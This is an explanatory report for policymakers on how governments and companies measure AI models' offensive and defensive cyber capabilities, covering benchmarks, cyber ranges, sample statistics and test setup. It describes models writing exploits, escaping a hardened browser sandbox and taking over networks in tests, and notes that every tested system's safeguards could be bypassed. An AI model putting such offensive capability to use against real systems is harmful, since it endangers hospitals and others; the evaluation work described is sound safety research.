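# Measuring the offensive and defensive cyber capabilities of AI for policymakers

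## What AI cyber capability means and why governments measure it

An AI system's cyber capability is its ability to attack or defend computers. This includes finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, moving through a network, detecting intruders and repairing the damage. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become better at these tasks as they have improved at reading and writing code, and since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test how well they perform them. The testing is difficult because attack and defense require many of the same skills. A model that finds a software flaw for a hospital's security team could also find it for a gang trying to extort the hospital.

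### One flaw in a hospital's software

Suppose a hospital keeps its X-rays and scans on a server that runs a commercial program. Years ago, one of the vendor's programmers made a mistake that causes the program, under certain conditions, to release files without checking who requested them. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone do what its owner did not allow. Nobody has noticed it, and it has not yet harmed anyone.

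Someone then goes through the program, perhaps with an AI model doing most of the reading, and finds the mistake. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the vendor does not know about it and so has no fix. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a method or program for gaining access or causing damage through the vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never yield an exploit that works reliably.

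Suppose a criminal gang gets there first. Security specialists divide such an attack into stages in various ways, but the outline is much the same. During reconnaissance, the gang finds out which hospitals run the program and can be reached from outside. It then uses the exploit to gain initial access to the imaging server. Next, it widens that access by acquiring an administrator's rights and moving on to other machines. Finally, it copies patient records, locks the hospital's files and demands payment.

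The hospital's best chance is to detect the intruder in between. A monitoring system has to raise an alert, and a person or another system has to judge the alert to be real and cut the intruder off. They may have little time to do this. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper from a body that brings governments and companies together, cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents. In the fastest of those intrusions, the median time from initial access to data theft was 72 minutes, about a quarter of the figure a year earlier.

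The remaining work is remediation, which means confirming a vulnerability, writing a fix and getting it installed. It starts with a report to the vendor, which needs a channel for receiving one. In July 2026, US agencies and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up such channels (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The vendor then has to reproduce the flaw, repair it and check that the repair doesn't break anything else. To install the fix, the hospital has to find an hour when it can take its imaging server down.

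A published fix can temporarily increase the risk to hospitals that are slow to install it, because it gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. The Paris Peace Forum describes attackers using models to turn published fixes into working exploits, which has cut the time between disclosure and exploitation from weeks to days or hours. By then the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it is still dangerous to anyone who has not installed the fix.

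If the vendor's staff had found the mistake with the same model, they could have had a fix ready before any gang knew of the flaw. AI can help at each of these points, but not necessarily equally, so a single figure for "cyber capability" hides where it helps and where it doesn't. A model might be excellent at reading code and poor at finding its way around an unfamiliar network, or good at proposing fixes that then sit in a queue for months.

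### Capability, behavior, use and harm

Public debate tends to run together four things that need separate evidence.

Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The Paris Peace Forum reports that in one recent evaluation, a model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network without human help in three of ten attempts. The network had no live defenders, so the result shows that the model can break into weakly defended systems on its own, but not whether it could break into a well-defended company.

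Behavior is what the model will do for a customer with its safeguards on, meaning the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that developers add to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards were improving and varied between companies, but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reported. A model may also help with a request it recognizes as risky. Scale AI tested about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Even when the models classed a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The rates may differ for hacking, but cyber testers have to check for this too.

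Evidence of use, meaning what attackers actually do with models, comes from security companies, the developers' own monitoring and the police. The Paris Peace Forum found that in most documented cases a person directs the work and a model helps with research, deceptive messages or scripts, and that fully autonomous attacks remain uncommon outside the laboratory. It also cites industry data in which AI-enabled operations rose by about 89 percent in 2025. That figure counts operations in which AI played some part, but does not measure how much the AI added. INTERPOL, the international police organization, regards how much AI adds as the harder question, because in many cases AI is one part of a scheme that would have existed anyway.

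Harm is the damage that results, such as stolen records, ransom payments and canceled operations. The average data breach cost about $4.4 million worldwide in 2025 and more than $10 million in the United States, but most published estimates do not separate out AI's contribution.

Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. If a laboratory trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house, capability rises, but the behavior of the models on sale, criminals' habits and hospitals' losses do not change. If a developer tightens a filter, its model behaves differently, but the underlying model is just as capable, and a gang using another model is unaffected. Use can grow without a new model, for instance when middlemen resell access to commercial systems through fraudulent accounts, and harm may hardly change if the access saves the gangs who buy it only a little effort. Harm can fall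 because hospitals have installed a fix or kept good backups, even if attackers are as active and well equipped as before. It can also rise because more hospitals have come to depend on the same vendor.

So a higher test score is not evidence of more damage, nor does a year with little damage show that models are weak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's results as what systems can do in controlled tests, and expressly not as an assessment of real-world risks today.

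Governments want to prevent harm, but data on harm arrive late. By the time hospitals have counted their losses, the model involved has been on the market for months. If it is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, its developer cannot take it back. Before release, officials therefore have to rely on tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The Paris Peace Forum accepts this but thinks the effort has become lopsided, with most of it over the past three years going into testing models in advance while the reporting of actual misuse has lagged behind. As a result, officials know much less about how people have misused models than about what models could do.

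### The decisions that depend on measurement

The most visible decision is whether a developer should release a model, and with what safeguards. Capability and behavior both matter for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but capability matters much more for an open-weight model because users can remove the safeguards. In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary so far. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing offensive capability before release, which Executive Order 14409 had called for in June.

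Staged access is a middle option between releasing a model and withholding it, in which a developer gives the model to selected users, usually defenders, before or instead of the public. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how much defenders get done with their head start. At a congressional hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a lawmaker applied this test to the responsible agency, asking whether it can turn early access to models into practical guidance and repaired systems for critical infrastructure operators.

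Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips or other technology abroad. To judge these controls, officials need to know how capable foreign models are and how quickly they are catching up. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, say in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that export controls and limits on access may buy time. They think these measures are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable, because capable models spread by many routes.

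The evidence needed for a public warning depends on whether it concerns future or current attacks. On June 22, 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced models might be able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That forecast was based on what AI models can do, whereas a warning that hospitals are under attack now would need evidence that attackers are using them.

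Governments also have to decide how to spend money on cyber defense. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, expects the sectors with the fewest resources to suffer most and to need federal help, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. A finance ministry that agrees still has to choose between, for example, paying for AI tools that find more flaws and paying for technicians to install fixes that are already available, and tests of attack skill offer little help with that choice.

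### Who measures and who uses the results

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both commercial and open-weight models, before and after release. Its cyber team uses self-contained hacking exercises and simulated networks, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks from commercial models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in the fall of 2026 it took the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI.
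- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows both trades.
- The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the country on cyber defense. It took part with AISI in a pilot in which teams used advanced models to look for flaws in government code, as Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reported.
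- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the lead civilian agency for protecting critical infrastructure, and it keeps a public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most powerful ones.
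- The laboratories that build the models test them first and with the fullest access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let CAISI test their models too, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- Contractors build and run tests for governments or on their own account. Scale AI developed its chemistry test with CAISI, and Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) ranks models by how well they find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks in a controlled network.

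These bodies differ considerably in resources. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader as of early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its reports on individual models' performance, so people outside the government depend more on the laboratories and the contractors.

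### The lack of an accepted framework

On June 24, 2026, the National Academies announced the results of a rapid expert consultation, a short study by a small group of specialists. The group expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the near term. It also says there are "no widely accepted frameworks" for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change.

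The terms of the consultation ruled out formal findings and recommendations, so this is the judgment of a few experts and carries less weight than a full Academies study would. It is still hard to dispute, because CAISI itself wrote in January, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge." AISI, the laboratories and Booz Allen all run tests, but each uses its own tasks, conditions and scoring, so an official who receives three of their reports cannot directly compare the results.

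Part of the problem is older than AI. The experts' brief assumed a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" in general, and they recall that in the early years of the internet capability was easy to demonstrate while security was hard to quantify. A successful attack has a visible effect, but a day on which a defense works looks the same as a day on which nobody attacked.

An accepted framework would first have to specify which stage of an attack or of remediation each test covers, and whether the result concerns capability, behavior, use or harm. It would also have to standardize the conditions and the number of attempts, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. For example, the network attack that succeeded three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, because ten attempts are so few. If the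 true rate is 30 percent and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting in at least once. A report therefore has to make clear whether its figure is the success rate for a single attempt or the chance of at least one success in several attempts.

On the defensive side, the framework would need to measure what happens after a model finds a flaw in systems like the hospital's. Counting the flaws a model finds is easy, but organizations already face tens of thousands of newly disclosed vulnerabilities a year, and the Paris Peace Forum sees the pressure shifting to deciding which to fix first. The number of fixes installed and the time taken to install them would be closer to what a health ministry wants to know.

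Tracking change over time is harder still. At the start of 2026, government institutes estimated that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete on its own was doubling about every four months, whereas three months earlier they had estimated closer to eight. Tests also become less useful as models approach full marks, and developers' models can become fitted to widely circulated questions, which is why Scale AI keeps its questions private, as FedScoop reported. A framework would need a way to replace old tests while keeping results comparable over time. To connect test scores with damage, it would also need incident reports that describe the role of AI in shared terms, which INTERPOL is also asking for.

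Parts of this exist in draft. CAISI's January document covers how to choose and run automated tests and report the results. In August, NIST released a four-stage method that organizations can use to build evaluations for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That should help a hospital chain, for example, decide what to buy, but custom tests are hard to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft CAISI released in November, covers uplift, the improvement in a person's or group's results when they use a given AI system. CAISI is taking comments on that draft until February 22, 2027.

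## Offensive capability: what tests of attack skill measure

Testers measure offensive capability by giving a model a target and a goal and counting how often it succeeds, so what a score means depends on the target. Most published results come from four kinds of test, which cover different parts of an attack like the one on the hospital. Capture-the-flag tasks cover a single skill. Exploit-writing tests cover turning a known mistake in the imaging program into a working way in. Tests on real products can also include finding the mistake. Simulated networks cover what the gang does once it is inside.

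### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers put a security weakness in the exercise themselves, so they know a solution exists. Marking is simple because the model either submits the right text or doesn't.

AISI sorts its tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on apprentice tasks at 50 percent, up from just over 10 percent in earlier testing. Four months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by the US company Anthropic, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert tasks. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025.

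A pass proves that the model has a particular skill, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code, in a setting where there is guaranteed to be a way in. The model may still be unable to combine such skills in a real attack, which chains together dozens of steps across many machines. Even if it is good at each step, it may lose track of what it has learned or fail to recover from a wrong turn. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists further weaknesses of these exercises, including their lack of realism and poor representation of defensive monitoring. These shortcomings led AISI, which had started by adapting public exercises, to build its own simulated networks.

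### Writing exploits for known flaws

Many tests of exploit writing pass a model if its input crashes the flawed program. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that this mixes up very different abilities. At the hospital, a crash would interrupt the imaging server for a while, whereas an attacker who can run their own code on the server can copy the patient records.

Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google Chrome and several other browsers that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model receives the flawed program, a short description of the flaw and the fix that V8's maintainers wrote. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of a round of reasoning and one action. V8's usual protections stay on. Lee and Brumley grade 16 separate steps, which they group into five tiers. From easiest to hardest, these are:

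1. Reaching the flaw (two steps). The model's input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. Triggering the flaw (three steps). The input makes the flawed version misbehave or crash, but not the fixed version.
3. Limited control of memory (four steps). The model can read and change data inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory that exists to contain this kind of damage.
4. General control of memory (five steps). The model can locate, read and change data outside the sandbox.
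5. Taking over (two steps). The model redirects the program and finally makes it run code of the attacker's choosing.

A program does all the grading. For the third and fourth tiers, it can place a fresh random value in memory and check whether the model's code retrieves it, so a model cannot pass by guessing or by claiming success. A model keeps credit for any step it has demonstrated, even if its later attempts fail to repeat that step. A score halfway up the ladder may therefore reflect several separate demonstrations rather than one program that performs all the credited steps.

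In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got as far as taking over, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that only counted crashes would have missed most of that gap.

A pass at the highest level shows that a model can turn a published fix into a working exploit against some of the most heavily protected software in everyday use. That matters to any organization that is slow to install updates. A pass doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw itself, because the fix reveals where it is. The exploit alone also doesn't give an attacker control of the victim's computer, because browsers have a further barrier around the process in which V8 runs.

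### Attacking real products

The security company Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others let it exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, solved 34, or 15 percent.

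| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and the levels below Elite did not predict the results well. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was slightly higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. In a statement such as "the model solves 39 percent of Hard challenges", "Hard" is therefore Irregular's forecast of difficulty, which these results did not support.

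Passing this kind of test is stronger evidence than finding a planted flaw, because the weakness exists in a product that people use and its maker can confirm it. GPT-6 Astra found a vulnerability in a widely deployed database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser's JavaScript engine and wrote a working exploit. But Irregular had switched off the browser's outer sandbox, so that exploit alone would not compromise a browser with ordinary settings.

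Failures against real products are harder to interpret than failures in capture-the-flag tasks, which contain a planted flaw that the model is known to have missed. A real product may have no flaw within reach, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The targets also change as their makers fix them, which is why Irregular ran both models on the same snapshot of the suite.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests, led by security experts, in which GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked hardened systems, meaning systems with weaknesses removed and protections added. Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Irregular concluded from its own tests that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two companies'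 tests used different targets and working conditions, so both accounts can be accurate, but the success is better evidence of what the model can do than the failure is.

### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can safely stage multi-step attacks or defenses. AISI has reported results on three ranges. The first, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that a model completed in three of ten attempts.

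The Last Ones simulates a small company network. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI built the attack route into the network and gives the model access at the start, so the range does not test the initial break-in. There are no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

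AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

The second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants. Like The Last Ones, it is a small network without defenses. In the April results, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the attempt did not test its skill with industrial equipment. The later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and by May 2026 models had solved both of AISI's ranges.

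AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that nobody planted a route for the models to find. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists defenses including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection software. The model had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and AISI told it nothing beyond that goal.

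*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, shortly before its release. The model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. All three models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure capability, not behavior.

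Both successful models did what AISI describes as original security research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed with known techniques. The work was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on this range. Some news coverage compared the fastest run with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one.

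Several features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network:

- The protection software worked automatically, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that shields login credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines ran software with security updates from before September 2026.
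- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The router mistake matters most for interpreting the results, because it meant the models started in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold, though they had no login details. A pass therefore shows that a model without safeguards can take over a small, hardened but unwatched network from a position close to the inside. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, to measure breaking in separately from moving around afterward.

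Testing attack skill with no one watching for the attacker leaves a serious gap, because a model can get better at taking over systems without getting better at avoiding detection. In a set of smaller exercises, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51 percent.

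AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling," because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. The same test can therefore overstate the danger to a closely monitored company and understate what the model could do when an expert uses it.

### What a handful of attempts can show

The plausible range of 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten attempts comes from a short calculation. It assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly three successes in ten is then

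120 × p^3 × (1 − p)^7

where 120 is the number of ways to pick which three of the ten attempts succeed. If p really is 30 percent, the formula gives about 27 percent. Even a model whose true rate is 30 percent will usually succeed some other number of times.

Statisticians take about 7 percent as the lowest plausible value of p because, at that rate, the chance of three or more successes is only 2.5 percent. They take about 65 percent as the highest because, at that rate, the chance of three or fewer successes is also 2.5 percent. The range between them is a 95 percent confidence interval. The same method gives the following intervals for AISI's results.

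| Range | Model | Results published | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
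| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is, on its own, weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview is more capable. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to solve, and that is better evidence of improvement.

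A score of zero needs to be interpreted just as carefully. Irregular's article doesn't give the number of Elite challenges in FrontierCyber. If there were only five, a model that solved none could still have a true success rate of up to 52 percent on challenges of that kind. With fifty, the limit would be about 7 percent.

These intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of one particular test. Twelve runs on Zero Energy are twelve attempts on the same network, so they show only how consistently the model beats that network. The 226 varied targets are much more informative about how it would do across different targets, even with fewer attempts at each, and the jump from 34 to 86 solved challenges is far too large for chance to explain.

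### Time horizons

Officials often want a single number that they can follow from one model to the next. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculates it in four steps:

1. It assigns each of its self-contained tasks the time a human expert would need. For over a third of the tasks, AISI timed real experts. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates.
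2. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write.
3. It uses the success rates on shorter and longer tasks to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.
4. It plots the horizons of the best models against time and fits an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

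The 16 minutes are the expert's time, not the model's. The model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes, since models have trouble with some tasks that experts finish quickly and easily complete some that take experts a long time.

AISI's latest published estimate of the horizon's doubling time, from February 2026, is 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. At the new rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the old rate. The new estimate doesn't depend on any single model, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend, and in May AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

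Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for general software engineering, imply 4.2 months. Doubling times are easier to compare than horizons, because a model's horizon is longer when the required success rate is lower. Lyptus put the horizon of two leading models at about three hours, but at a success rate of 50 percent.

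The method is less reliable for the best models. To find a model's 80 percent horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI had very few for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the resulting horizons understate what the models could do with more tokens.

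### Epoch AI's combined index

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's tasks and ranges, ExploitBench and several tests by the laboratories. A plain average would not work, because no model has taken every test and some tests are much harder than others.

Epoch's general method for such indices gives each model one number for its ability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which reflects how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

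1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took.

Epoch plotted the models' abilities by date and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is for the stronger version, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5. Part of the public dispute over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional arose because the two sides were sometimes talking about different versions.

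Most of the fifteen benchmarks in the index test exploit writing and only one focuses on defense, so the index supports a narrower claim than its name suggests. When Epoch published the analysis in June 2026, it knew of no test that measured how well models find flaws in source code and still left the best models room to improve. Epoch could therefore conclude that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but not that it was a comparable advance in finding them. Companies with access to the model did report a steeply rising number of flaws, but spending on the search for flaws also rose steeply.

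### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Under the formula behind Epoch's index, with a slope of 1, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 95 percent, and a model five units above it about 99 percent. This large difference in ability produces a gap of only four points, which could easily come from flaws in the test or a little luck instead. Some of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were already saturated, so the two models looked more alike than they were.

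A benchmark can be saturated at a score well below 100 percent. ExploitGym requires a model to exploit each of 898 real vulnerabilities to run its own code, but the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the vulnerabilities allow this in the standard setting. A model that scores 60 percent may therefore have solved nearly all the tasks that can be solved.

ExploitBench challenged the best models for about four months. In May 2026, the best model used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent. OpenAI was wary of the result because the flaws and their fixes had been public for some time. This made contamination possible, meaning that the model may have seen the test's problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public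 between June and August 2026.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that Astra ran its own code in 39.0 percent of cases on the new set. The figure is second-hand, because the text of OpenAI's announcement says only that Astra's rate was "much higher" than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It presumably averages several attempts at each flaw, since 39 percent of 20 flaws is not a whole number.

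Contamination may not account for the whole 61-point gap, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty. According to Epoch, experts know or strongly suspect that the flaws in ExploitBench would let an attacker run code. OpenAI selected its 20 for their severity and recency, and some of them may be impossible to exploit. Astra also discovered two zero-days in V8 during the test and used them as part of an attack. This goes beyond the skill the test was meant to measure, and the lower score leaves it out.

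Zero Energy became too easy even faster. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two of the first three models it tested solved it in every completed run. Success rate therefore can't rank those two models, but time and cost still differ. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

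## Elicitation: how the test setup changes the score

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, and it can change a result as much as a new model can. By mid-2026, the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours at AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, it was 14 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Both figures depend on the harness, the budget and the rule for deciding what counts as success, so neither is the models' "real" score.

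### Tools, memory and instructions

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps notes when the record of earlier work gets too long. Without these notes, a model attacking a hospital's network might lose a password it found several hundred commands earlier. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also counts the rules on permissions, retries, time limits and when to stop as part of the harness.

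In the widest reported effect, the same model's pass rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. This result comes from a comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, part of the research by Liu and colleagues on AgentFlow, a program that automatically searches for better harnesses. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison. AgentFlow also ran an open-weight model against a production web browser and found ten zero-days, all of which the vendor confirmed. That search used 192 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for seven days.

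Other comparisons found smaller effects. Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) lists scores from 58.0 to 81.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in four harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three harnesses each and found differences of at most 8 percentage points, although tokens per solved task varied as much as 40-fold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with a minimal one on sequences of coding requests. None of the three raised any model's score, and one lowered a model's score by 29.3 points.

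Faults in the tests may explain some of the disagreement. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark used for AgentFlow, revised 28 tasks. Eight tasks had allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid approach. A public ranking may also include some poor harnesses, so the gap between bottom and top may exaggerate what a competent tester would gain. None of these comparisons involved attacking a network, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But an attacker can try several harnesses and needs only one that works, so the best result matters more than the average.

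Hints can also raise the score. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness that produced working exploits for 4 of 25 web applications when it had to find the flaw itself, and for 10 when the testers told it where the flaw was.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids commercial harnesses because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. Using one plain harness for all models makes comparisons fairer but may understate what every model can do. Governments need the shared harness to track progress and the best available harness to judge how dangerous a model is.

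### Attempts and computing budget

A team led by AISI allowed models up to 999 submissions per run on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. In some runs the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in others they received only an acknowledgment. Telling a model whether it succeeded is realistic for breaking into a server, since attackers can usually see whether they got in. It is less realistic for staying hidden, because defenders who have spotted an intruder may not react at once.

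Testers can also use the same budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Short attempts helped most with question-and-answer tasks and least with tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist, as they do on a network. Ten one-hour attempts on a simulated network may therefore be a poor substitute for one ten-hour attempt.

Hard cyber tasks require a large token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set on its ranges.

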